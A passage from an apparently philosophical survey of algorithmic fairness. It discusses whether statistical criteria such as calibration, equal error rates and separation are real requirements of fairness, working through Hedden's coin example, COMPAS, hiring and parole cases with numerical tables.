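Suppose two people accept the same diagram, in which members of B repay less often because they earn less. One permits the pathway through income because a lender has to know whether borrowers can afford the repayments. The other forbids it because discrimination by employers lowered those incomes. Under the algorithm of Plecko and Bareinboim, the first person wants predictions that reproduce the effect of income and the second wants predictions without it, even though they may agree about the data.

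Most of the researchers accept that causal analysis can't make this decision. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, and Silva calls the choice a value judgement that nobody should leave to an automated procedure. Plecko and Bareinboim expect law and social consensus to settle which pathways count as business necessities. More recent work also depends on prior assumptions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends counterfactual fairness because it corrects for the historical barriers each applicant faced, but only "within the assumed causal graph".

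*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes a more modest case for causal models, as tools for identifying the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. In the income example, such a model would at least help the two people find what they disagree about. If one of them doubted that lower incomes explained the defaults, they could compare borrowers from A and B who earn the same. If they both accepted that explanation, they would have to argue about whether a lender may act on a disadvantage that employers created.

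## Is every statistical criterion a requirement of fairness?

Two people may use a causal diagram to identify exactly what they disagree about and still want criteria that can't all be satisfied at once. Some philosophers question whether fairness requires all of these criteria. An impossibility theorem creates a dilemma only if it does. If a lender can violate separation without being unfair to anyone, then it can choose calibration over separation without being any less fair.

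Hedden argues this way in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, which tests eleven criteria against one imaginary case. Most of them have already been discussed. The others require groups to have the same overall error rate, the same ratio of false positive to false negative rates, equally reliable negative predictions, or the same ratio of predicted positives to actual positives.

### Coins and rooms

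Everyone in a population gets a random biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the chance on each person's label as their score, and predicts that their coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people whose coins are labelled 0.75 and 8 whose coins are labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people whose coins are labelled 0.6 and 10 whose coins are labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then has 9 + 1 = 10 "heads people" and room B has 6 + 4 = 10, so the base rates are equal.

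| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads people (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, among tails people (false positive rate) | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted tails, among heads people (false negative rate) | 10% | 40% |
| Heads people, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

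Each room has 10 tails people. In A, 3 of them had coins labelled 0.75, so the predictor wrongly predicted heads for 3 in 10, which is the false positive rate. In B, 4 of them had coins labelled 0.6, so the rate is 4 in 10. The average score of heads people is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.6875 in A and (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 in B. Of the eleven criteria, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, since 75% of the people who score 0.75 are heads people, and likewise for the other scores.

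The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair predictor violates it.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. It violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of the other ten. The third premise is arithmetic, so the dispute is mostly about the second. Hedden means that the predictor is not unfair to individuals because of their group. It gives the same label the same score in both rooms, the label is clearly the right thing to use, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.

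Equal base rates make the example more striking, because the theorems then allow all the criteria to hold together. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 would satisfy calibration and balance in both rooms. But it would mean ignoring the labels, which are the only relevant information, and it's hard to see how that would make the predictions fairer.

### Clear and unclear cases

Room A's members are easier to predict than room B's. In room A, predicting heads for a 0.75 coin is wrong 25% of the time, and predicting tails for a 0.125 coin is wrong 12.5% of the time. For the coins in room B, the better guess is wrong 40% of the time.

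This is an example of what researchers call infra-marginality. On one view, fairness requires the same cut-off for everyone, so that the least promising people accepted from each group are equally promising. Error rates also depend on how far everyone else is from the cut-off, which a decision-maker who applies the same standard to all cannot control.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a requirement of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, sets out the reasoning. A higher false positive rate in their own group gives people no reason to prefer belonging to the other group. Without such a reason they have no complaint about the procedure, and if nobody has a complaint, the procedure isn't unfair. If someone in room B has a 0.6 coin that lands tails, the predictor got that person wrong, but it would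 have made the same mistake about the same coin in room A. The 40% false positive rate describes the room, not the risk that this person ran.

The reasoning works for coins because moving a coin to another room doesn't change the coin. Applying it to COMPAS means comparing a black defendant with a white defendant who has the same record and the same questionnaire answers. Someone who thinks policing gave the black defendant a longer record will want to change the record too, as counterfactual fairness does. Under that comparison, the black defendant might well have reason to prefer belonging to the other group.

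### Rooms without a history

Hedden admits that the rooms are unlike races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect which coin a person has. The defence is that a single counterexample, however artificial, can refute a claim about what fairness always requires.

That is correct, but someone who favours equal error rates can require them only for certain groups. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2021), for example, focuses on "socially salient groups" such as sexes and religions, not people with even house numbers. The coin example doesn't refute a requirement limited to salient groups.

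Restricting the claim in this way doesn't help much by itself. Suppose that, by chance, everyone in room A is white and everyone in room B is black. The groups are now as salient as any, but the predictor still uses the same labels and doesn't seem any less fair. That judgment would change if there were a reason why one group had the less informative labels.

Differences between real groups usually have an explanation. If 40 people with these coins were split at random into two rooms of 20, this particular split would come up about once in 138 billion tries. With many thousands of people, random assignment would almost certainly come very close to satisfying all eleven criteria. A large gap between large groups therefore calls for an explanation, and the coin example works by leaving that explanation out.

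We can put one back without changing any numbers. Suppose the rooms are two neighbourhoods and heads means repaying a loan. Banks refused to serve neighbourhood B for decades, so the lender has little data on its residents, and most of their scores are close to 0.5. Of the ten people in each neighbourhood who would repay, the lender refuses one in A and four in B. Its scores are still calibrated. But the lender could find out more about people in B, whereas nobody can improve on a coin's true label. The four creditworthy people refused in B can complain that they were turned down because banks had neglected their neighbourhood.

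Hedden could agree that something here is unfair but deny that the predictor is. The fault might lie in the background conditions or in how people use the scores, and the remedy might belong there too. Hedden's analogy is a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more than others. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. This is sensible advice for someone who controls both policies, but a company that sells risk scores doesn't set taxes. Hedden accepts that designers sometimes have good reason to modify a fair algorithm when nobody can deal with the harm elsewhere. In those cases, Hedden and a defender of equal error rates disagree mostly about whether to call the original algorithm unfair.

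### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the example involves an unusual kind of prediction. One can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to look at what similar people did, which is more like tossing a thousand similar coins once each. Nearly all machine learning about people, including COMPAS, works this second way.

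Viganò and colleagues think the difference is moral. A car insurer might have two pricing models, one trained only on a customer's own driving and the other on data from many drivers, including some of the customer's age and sex. It isn't the customer's fault if other people of that age drive dangerously. They draw on the principle that people should be treated as individuals, which they take to be a real moral reason, though one that other reasons can override. For example, an emergency doctor may rely on statistics about other patients to save a life. Predicting from other people's data therefore needs a justification, and they suggest that good overall results may not be enough. The harm of wrong predictions might also have to be in proportion across groups, and equal error rates might achieve this.

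Viganò and colleagues compare Hedden to someone who finds a healthy red whale and concludes that whales needn't be blue to be healthy. This is true of whales in general, but another kind of whale might need to be blue. Similarly, equal error rates could be unnecessary for coin-like predictions but necessary for predictions based on other people. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to have shown that equal error rates are necessary for those predictions, or to know which criterion would be.

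The reply relies on the principle about individuals, which is controversial. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that one can judge anybody without generalising. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalising from a person's own past is different from generalising from other people's. But if the coin labels came from tests on identical coins that belong to other people, the predictions would depend on other people's data, and nobody in either room seems to have a new reason to complain.

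The reply doesn't apply to Hedden's second version of the argument, in which the subjects of any calibrated algorithm for predicting loan defaults are randomly assigned to two rooms. The algorithm may have learned from thousands of other borrowers, and people may have acquired their credit histories unfairly. Error rates can still differ between the rooms without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room. Generalising from other people therefore can't be what makes equal error rates a requirement of fairness, and any such requirement would have to depend on the group's history.

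Viganò and colleagues make a stronger point in answer to a different objection. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who warned against assuming that a morally important factor must make a difference in every case. Hedden says that since the coin predictor is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates don't count against it even slightly. That may be right about the coins, but unequal error rates could still count against other predictors.

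### A revised form of equal error rates

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, counts the philosopher David Gray Grant among those who have tried to rehabilitate criteria that others had dismissed. Grant defends a new version of equal error rates. One way to protect the criterion from the coin example is to compare people who are equally qualified at the time of the decision, rather than people whose outcomes turn out the same.

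In the coin example, the relevant qualification is having a coin that favours heads. The predictor gets this right for all 40 people, so it makes no errors in either room and satisfies the revised criterion. Someone whose 0.6 coin lands tails is unlucky, but the predictor is still right that the coin favours heads. In other cases the qualification is a settled fact, such as whether a defendant committed a past crime. Everyone's true chance is then 0 or 1, so a predictor with access to those chances would also make no errors.

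The revision is reasonable, but it makes the criterion much harder to check. A court can find out who was arrested again, but not who was disposed to offend when the judge made the decision. ProPublica's error rates count new arrests, so they would be only indirect evidence of a violation. The revised criterion still conflicts with calibration in many cases. If race still helps predict risk after a court has used all its other evidence, calibrated scores have to take race into account, and two equally dangerous defendants can then get different scores.

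Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that a prediction model can't be unfair in itself, and that unfairness comes from using it in a particular context. If so, the coin predictor is fair for a trivial reason and the example has no bearing on loans or bail. Hedden replies that one could attach prizes to the predictions without creating any unfairness between the rooms, and that beliefs can wrong people even before anyone acts on them. In 1995, a woman at a club assumed that the black historian John Hope Franklin, who was there to host a dinner, was a member of staff, and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers would say that her belief wronged him before she spoke.

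### Is calibration required?

Calibration passes the coin test because the predictor reports everybody's true chance, and any predictor that does so is calibrated in every group. Passing the test doesn't show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden gives a separate, more tentative reason to think it does. If calibration fails, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups, which "seems to amount to" treating people differently because of their group.

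But calibration can require different treatment. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Giving everyone 0.2 would be blind to room membership but miscalibrated in both rooms. To be calibrated and useful, a predictor has to take into account which room people are in. Hedden would rather give up blindness than calibration.

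Loi and Heitz argue that the answer depends on who uses the scores. They define unfairness as a form of discrimination: roughly, treating people worse because they belong to a salient group, in a way that tends to leave the group worse off. In their first example, a service tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, so the expected benefit is

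$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

and one should watch if p is above 0.5. The service is calibrated for women but not for men. If films are spread evenly over all values of p, Ann gains 0.25 per film on average. If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he also watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of liking, and his average gain falls to 0.21. Men in general do worse than women because of the miscalibration, so it counts as discrimination.

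Equal error rates wouldn't protect Bob. Suppose men and women are misled into watching films equally often, but those films have a 10% chance of pleasing the men and a 40% chance of pleasing the women. The expected loss from each mistake is then 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

In the second example, a judge classifies defendants as high or low risk. The error rates are the same for men and women but the base rates differ, so "high risk" implies a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who wouldn't have reoffended. The average harm to such people is the same for both sexes, so neither sex is worse off and the lack of calibration isn't unfair.

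This example is less decisive than the first. Men and women are harmed equally only if we average over the people who wouldn't reoffend. If 60 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men wouldn't reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of those people in each group, then 12 women and 10 men are wrongly detained, so women as a whole do worse. The example also violates only predictive parity, which concerns the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and which Hedden had already rejected. The risk score behind the verdicts could be perfectly calibrated. Loi and Heitz mention a variant in which the score is uncalibrated too, and only this variant counts against calibration itself.

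### The same question in hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen compares the courtroom to a job market. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply for a post, 180 men and 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. If researchers sent it identical CVs under male and female names, they would find no bias.

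| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Qualified, among those judged qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| Error rates | 10% | 10% |

Few people would call this committee biased against men, although its approval is much stronger evidence about a man than about a woman. Giving men five extra points would bring the two percentages closer together, but most people would see that as a bias in men's favour. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three common beliefs can't all be true: that lack of calibration isn't unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect. He considers several possible differences, such as the use of an algorithm or the involvement of the state, but finds none convincing, so he would give up the belief about sentencing.

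Strictly, this is another failure of predictive parity. But we can extend the example to scores by asking the committee to report how likely each applicant is to be qualified. If it ignores sex, it will give everyone it approves a score of 69%, because 180 of the 260 are qualified. To be calibrated for each sex, the scores would have to be 84% for an approved man and 27% for an approved woman with an identical CV. An employer who hired only people with scores above 50% would then turn away all 66 women, including the 18 who are qualified. Hedden's preference for calibration over blindness seems harmless with unlabelled coins, but it is much harder to accept here.

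Lippert-Rasmussen points out that Long's argument about preferences also works against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected had a 10% chance of being accepted, and his chance would have been the same if he had been a woman. He has no reason to wish he had been a woman, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint.

Lippert-Rasmussen limits the conclusion to miscalibration that comes from unequal base rates. If men and women were equally qualified on average, a gap like this would suggest that the committee was biased. He is also more confident that hiring and sentencing need the same standard than he is about what that standard is. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness.

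### One person, many groups

Hu argues that because everyone belongs to many groups, calibration can't make a score mean the same thing for everyone, though its defenders hope it can. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows what share of each group has the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
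| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the average chance of the outcome is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so an 8 is equally good evidence across races and ages. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman of 20, has an 80% chance as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as all three. Philosophers call this dependence on the chosen group the reference class problem. Calibration by race settles what Emily's score means only if race is the right class for her, and nobody has argued that it is.

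Hu adds that if we could identify the right class for every person, we could look up each person's chance directly and wouldn't need calibration for reassurance. A failure of calibration among women also doesn't show that an algorithm treated Emily badly because she is a woman. The algorithm may have combined dozens of facts about her without singling out her sex. Hu finds the same gap between groups and individuals in arguments for other criteria, including Eva's base rate tracking.

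Calibration by race still has some value despite this objection. If a judge knows only a defendant's score and race, calibration by race means the judge has no reason to read the score differently for black and white defendants. That assurance is worth having in a court with a history of reading scores differently by race. But it depends on what the judge knows, and a judge who also learns Emily's sex has a reason to lower the estimate from 80%.

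One possible answer is multicalibration, which requires calibration in many groups at once, including combinations such as young white women. In Emily's case, an algorithm calibrated in all eight groups could no longer give an 8 to people whose chances range from 60% to 100%. Hu accepts that this may make predictions more accurate, but says it solves the problem only to the extent that it finds the right class for each person. As with Spanning, only perfect prediction could achieve calibration in every possible group.

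In practice, auditors also have enough data to check calibration only in fairly large groups. Ten yes-or-no facts about each person define 1,024 combinations, and with ten possible scores there are 10,240 cells to check. ProPublica's 6,150 black and white defendants would fill only about 60% of those cells even if no two shared one, and nobody can estimate a rate from one person.

If calibration can't hold in every group, someone has to choose which groups matter. Eva would choose socially and historically important groups, and would let errors within them cancel out. Hu discusses Eva's example of an insurer that scores drivers by credit history alone.

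| | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

A score of 5% overstates the risk of old drivers more than that of young ones, and a score of 10% does the reverse. If the four groups are the same size, the average accident rate and the average score are the same for young and old, so Eva considers the insurer fair to both even though calibration fails. Hu doubts that many people would agree. Credit history does not predict how young drivers behave, yet the insurer doubles the score of young drivers with bad credit. Old drivers with good credit would also find little comfort in the fact that old drivers with bad credit benefit from the scoring.

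### How much of the conflict is left?

If Hedden is right, at most one criterion on the list is a requirement of fairness, so the requirements can't conflict. The theorems would then not show that every lender must be unfair, though a lender with calibrated scores might still have reasons to equalise its error rates.

Rejecting calibration as well leaves no statistical criterion that fairness requires in every case. This also removes the general dilemma, but a dilemma can still arise in a particular case. In Loi and Heitz's examples, a film service needs calibrated scores because its users act on them, and a judge needs equal error rates because of how the harm is distributed. A court that gives judges a risk score to interpret, and detains people based on it, may have both reasons. If base rates differ between groups, the court can't fully satisfy both criteria.

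The coin example shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove that COMPAS is unfair. It leaves open whether the gap in error rates arose only because more black defendants had true risks above the cut-off, or also because policing and poor evidence made some of them look riskier than they were.

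## Do the criteria express different ideas of fairness?

The COMPAS data leave open who really reoffended and why the groups differ. Suppose a court learned who reoffended and everyone agreed on why the groups differ. If base rates were still unequal and prediction still imperfect, the theorems would still apply, and people might still prefer different criteria.

Philosophers often distinguish a concept, the general idea that people share when they use a word, from a conception, a particular account of what that idea requires. Two people might agree that a fair procedure doesn't disadvantage anyone for an arbitrary reason, but disagree about which reasons are arbitrary. They share a concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it. If one of them used "fair" to mean only "applied exactly as written", they would have different concepts, and their disagreement would partly result from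 using the word differently. They might also agree about what fairness requires but disagree about how much it matters compared with other goals, such as public safety.

### One principle with two readings

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that separation and sufficiency are incompatible readings of one principle. In their main example, adapted from Long, a fallible grader marks 606 exam papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students. Each paper deserves either an A or a B.

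| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| A papers graded A | 2 | 200 |
| A papers graded B | 100 | 1 |
| B papers graded A | 1 | 100 |
| B papers graded B | 200 | 2 |

In each group, two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are right, so sufficiency holds exactly. But a Muslim student who wrote an A paper was almost certain to get an A, while a Buddhist student who wrote one had a 2% chance. The grader also does little more than grade by religion. It gets 404 papers right, and giving every Muslim student an A and every Buddhist student a B would get 402 right.

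The principle, fair equality of chances, requires that equally deserving people have the same expected benefit whichever socially salient group they belong to:

$$E[U \mid J=j, G=A] = E[U \mid J=j, G=B] \quad \text{for every } j.$$

U is the benefit or harm that a person receives. J, the justifier, is whatever makes it just for one person to receive more than another, such as need, effort or merit. Specifying U and J requires a separate theory of which outcomes are just.

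- If the justifier is the true label and the benefit is the decision, the principle becomes **separation**.
- If the justifier is the decision and the benefit is the true label, it becomes **sufficiency**.

In the exam, separation compares the chances of an A grade among students whose papers are equally good, while sufficiency compares the chances of having written an A paper among students with the same grade. A good paper is what makes a student deserving, and the grade is the reward, so this principle supports separation and implies that the grader is unfair. It would support sufficiency only if the grade made a student deserving and having written a good paper were the reward.

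Loi and colleagues also apply separation to a city programme meant to give cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. If black children are more likely to leave early, a larger share of the black recipients will have needed the money, just as approvals were more reliable in group A of the loan example. This seems to favour white children, but Loi and colleagues accept it because their principle compares children with the same need.

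Loi and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and advises the riskier drivers not to. They assume that drivers who were advised to race deserve to survive, while those who ignored a warning have no comparable claim. The recommendation is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so men and women who received the same advice must be equally likely to survive. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose an unusual moral theory to produce this result. The theory also leaves out the pleasure of racing. The company could advise nearly every woman not to race and still satisfy the principle, as long as the survival rates matched.

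Specifying the principle can be hard even when nobody disputes the causes. Suppose the grader is bad at judging young students' papers, and the Buddhist students are younger on average. Beigang, who compares matched members of each group, would see a bias against the young but not against Buddhists. Loi and colleagues think the grading is also unfair to Buddhists if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society. Both sides agree on what the grader is doing wrong, but they disagree about whether a religious group can complain of a disadvantage that its religion did not cause.

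Almost any criterion can be made to fit the principle. For example, if everyone is equally deserving and the decision is the benefit, the principle requires equal approval rates, which is independence for yes-or-no decisions. That two criteria fit the same principle is therefore weak evidence that their supporters share a concept of fairness. Better evidence would be that the supporters accept what the principle implies, including a claim about what people deserve.

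### What are people accountable for?

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, makes these claims explicit. It starts from equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend only on things for which they are accountable. It compares what people get with what they ought to get under this ideal, and requires that, among equally deserving people, the difference has the same distribution in each group.

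| Criterion | What a person ought to get depends on | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing, as it is the same for everyone | The decision |
| Separation | The true label | The decision |
| Sufficiency, for yes-or-no decisions | The decision | The true label |

So someone who uses separation assumes that people with the same label are equally accountable for it, which accurate labels don't guarantee. For example, the two people who ruled differently on the pathway through income could agree that every label is accurate and still disagree about whether borrowers are accountable for defaults that low incomes caused.

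The reason to treat a prediction as the thing people are accountable for is less obvious. Heidari and colleagues point to drink-driving laws, which punish equally dangerous drivers equally, whether or not they crash, because crashing is largely a matter of luck. They also describe an online course with a difficult oral exam that students can't retake for a year if they fail. A model uses each student's study habits to predict whether they will pass, and the students use the prediction to decide when to take the exam. Only passing has value in itself, so students with the same prediction should be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

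Heidari and colleagues link the criteria to two theories of equal opportunity. In their example, two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. On a view based on Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. On a luck egalitarian view, taken from Roemer, an employer should compare people by their rank within their own sex. Alice then ranks equally with Ben, because she is the more educated woman and he is the more educated man, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice. Heidari and colleagues derive independence and separation from the first view and sufficiency from the second.

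The last derivation works only if the same share of each group gets a positive decision, because it treats everyone with a positive decision as having one rank and everyone with a negative decision as having another. In the exam example, a student halfway up the Buddhist ranking has a B and a student halfway up the Muslim ranking has an A. By Roemer's rule these two are equally deserving, but sufficiency never compares them. The later principle of Loi and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares people with the same decision and doesn't use ranks.

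Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility theorems as contradictions between "different and irreconcilable moral assumptions". They think usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to satisfy both criteria. If so, the theorems rarely force a decision-maker to be unfair, but people still have to agree on which assumption is acceptable.

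### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) thinks it is a mistake to describe the two sides in the COMPAS dispute as holding different conceptions of fairness. In her view, predictive parity concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, while error rates concern how we should treat people.

Two of her examples show that belief alone doesn't determine action. After a bat gets into a house, a doctor believes that a baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but treats the baby anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a mistaken conviction is worse than a mistaken award of damages.

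She then imagines a disease test with these results for two groups of 100 people:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive test | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative test | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative test | 14 | 57 |

In either group, a patient who tests positive has about a 75% chance of being ill, so a doctor can interpret a positive result without knowing the patient's group. But the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues.

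Distinguishing belief from action does not remove the conflict. Suppose the doctor treats everyone with a positive test and wants sick Blues to have the same chance of treatment as sick Greens. Among people who tested negative, the doctor would have to treat about 84% of the Blues, picked at random, and none of the Greens, even though 28% of these Blues are sick, compared with 30% of these Greens. The doctor's beliefs are the same as before, but the principle of treating people alike when the evidence about them is equally strong now conflicts with the principle of giving equally ill people the same chance of treatment. Hellman takes the first principle seriously, since she says it would be discriminatory to convict black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones.

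Treating sufficiency as a matter of belief is also too simple when people act on predictions about themselves. In the online course, a student who trusts a misleading prediction may lose a year. Hedden, who defends calibration, would add that a belief can itself wrong someone. Hellman acknowledges that some philosophers think moral reasons affect what we should believe.

She prefers **error ratio parity**, which requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same in each group. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting an innocent person. A tool with very different ratios for two races may be treating one like airline passengers and the other like criminal defendants. Based on ProPublica's figures, COMPAS's ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and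 0.5 for white defendants.

Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, not as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on how strong the evidence is against the people in each group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court applying its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio than it does when the police arrest suspects.

Unlike separation, error ratio parity can hold together with predictive parity when base rates differ. In the original loan example, the lender refuses 20% of repayers in A and approves 20% of defaulters, and 86% of approved applicants repay. If the lender could predict better in B, it might approve 36 of the 40 repayers and 6 of the 60 defaulters. Both error rates in B would then be 10%, and 86% of approved applicants would again repay. Predictive parity would hold, and so would error ratio parity, because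 the ratio of the two error rates would be 1 in each group. But a repayer in A would still be twice as likely to be refused as a repayer in B, which would not satisfy someone who wants equal error rates across groups.

### Equal chances for equal claims

Sune Holm also tries to find a single idea behind the criteria. Castro and Loi set out and reject his argument in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*. Holm relies on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, it can't satisfy both, but it can give them equal chances by drawing lots.

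According to Holm, each criterion identifies a group of people with equal claims and gives them equal chances. Under equal false positive rates, for example, all defendants who won't reoffend have an equal claim to release. Claims depend instead on predictions under predictive parity. Holm thinks that claims can only be based on outcomes, which favours the criteria that equalise error rates. Castro and Loi are not convinced, but they object to an earlier step in his argument.

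They object that a group's error rate isn't any individual's chance of error. Most algorithms always give the same answer for the same inputs. When the lender approves 80% of repayers in each group, each repayer's application still either meets the lender's rule or doesn't, so that person's chance of approval is 1 or 0.

Taken literally, Broome's principle would require much more than equal error rates. Suppose every kind of application the lender receives comes from some people who would repay and some who wouldn't. To give every repayer the same chance of a loan, the lender would have to give every kind of application the same chance, and so every defaulter too, which only a lottery among all applicants would do. The kidney example doesn't have this problem because the hospital already knows which patients have equal claims.

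Castro and Loi allow that a weaker version might work, in which the lender owes equal chances to the average man and the average woman among those who would repay. But someone would have to explain why the lender's obligations would depend on averages. Loi and colleagues appeal instead to the intuition that undeserved inequality between socially salient groups matters morally, even if some individuals within each group are luckier than others.

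### Different criteria for different settings

Pluralists think different settings call for different criteria and that no single one defines fairness. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, offer three settings that support this view. Every qualified applicant benefits from a job interview. A loan benefits people who can repay it and harms those who will default. A preventive treatment with severe side effects benefits only patients who would otherwise get the disease. Weerts and colleagues argue that a fair distribution depends on why the groups differ, how the decision affects people and what moral claim people have to the result. For example, approving loans for equal shares of the people who will default in two groups exposes equal shares of them to harm.

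This advice is compatible with the view that there is one concept of fairness, since fair equality of chances also leads to separation in one setting and sufficiency in another. The two views have different implications when both criteria seem to matter in the same setting.

Suppose the exam grader now satisfies separation by giving an A to 80% of A papers and 20% of B papers in each group. A smaller share of Buddhist students wrote A papers, so only 67% of their A grades are correct, compared with 89% for Muslim students. An employer who learns this may discount a Buddhist student's A. Students who wrote A papers have the same chance of an A grade in both groups, but the grade is worth less to the Buddhist students. A pluralist can say that fairness requires both equal chances of the grade and grades that are worth the same, and that the school can't provide both. A defender of the single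 principle can reply that the real benefit is the job, so the school should try to give students who wrote equally good papers equal chances of a job. This reply is coherent, but it makes the school responsible for what employers do.

### A case with no disputed facts

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, applies several moral principles to one invented set of parole predictions.

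| | 600 white prisoners | 200 black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk, would not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

The tool labels half of each group high risk, and 90% of the people with that label would reoffend. Leben suggests that someone who judges designers by their intentions would call this fair, because the designers intend the classifications and only foresee the unequal errors. Someone who cares most about preventing harm to people who don't deserve it would object that the tool gives the high-risk label to 17% of black prisoners who would not reoffend, but to only 10% of white prisoners who would not.

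A libertarian might instead forbid the tool to increase existing inequalities. The 7-point gap in false positive rates then seems acceptable, because the groups' base rates, 48% and 70%, differ by 22 percentage points. But Leben's formula compares ratios, and by that measure the gap is too large, because the false positive rates differ by a factor of 1.7 and the base rates by a factor of 1.4. People who share a principle may therefore disagree about how to measure whether a tool satisfies it.

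Suppose three members of a parole board accept the table and the labels, and agree on why the base rates differ. The board keeps people in prison if they are labelled high risk and releases the others.

The first member thinks a prisoner's claim to release depends on the evidence available now. The high-risk label is equally reliable for both races, so this member doesn't think the tool is unfair to black prisoners. If anything, it is too lenient towards them, since half of the black prisoners it labels low risk would reoffend, compared with 7% of the white ones. The second member thinks the claim depends on what a prisoner would do if released, and calls the tool unfair to black prisoners because more of the peaceful black prisoners than of the peaceful white ones stay in prison.

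These two members reach opposite verdicts from the same facts because they hold different conceptions of fairness, though they seem to share the concept. Both think that people with equal claims should have equal prospects whatever their race, but they disagree about what gives someone a claim. Their dispute is not just about a word, because even if each used a different term for their own idea of fairness, they would still disagree about whether the board owes black prisoners a change of policy.

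The third member agrees with the second that the tool is unfair but would keep using it. To equalise the false positive rates, the board could release 42 of the high-risk black prisoners at random, but about 38 of them would reoffend. Or it could detain another 23 low-risk white prisoners at random, about 22 of whom would not have reoffended. The second option makes some people worse off without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group. Philosophers call this levelling down. The third member thinks neither option is worth the harm it would do. The second and third members therefore disagree about public safety and the harm of imprisonment, not about what fairness requires.

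The clearest case of a different concept would be a fourth member who calls the tool fair because the board applied it to everyone in the same way. If that is all this member means by "fair", the others can agree that the tool is fair in that sense and still object to the policy.

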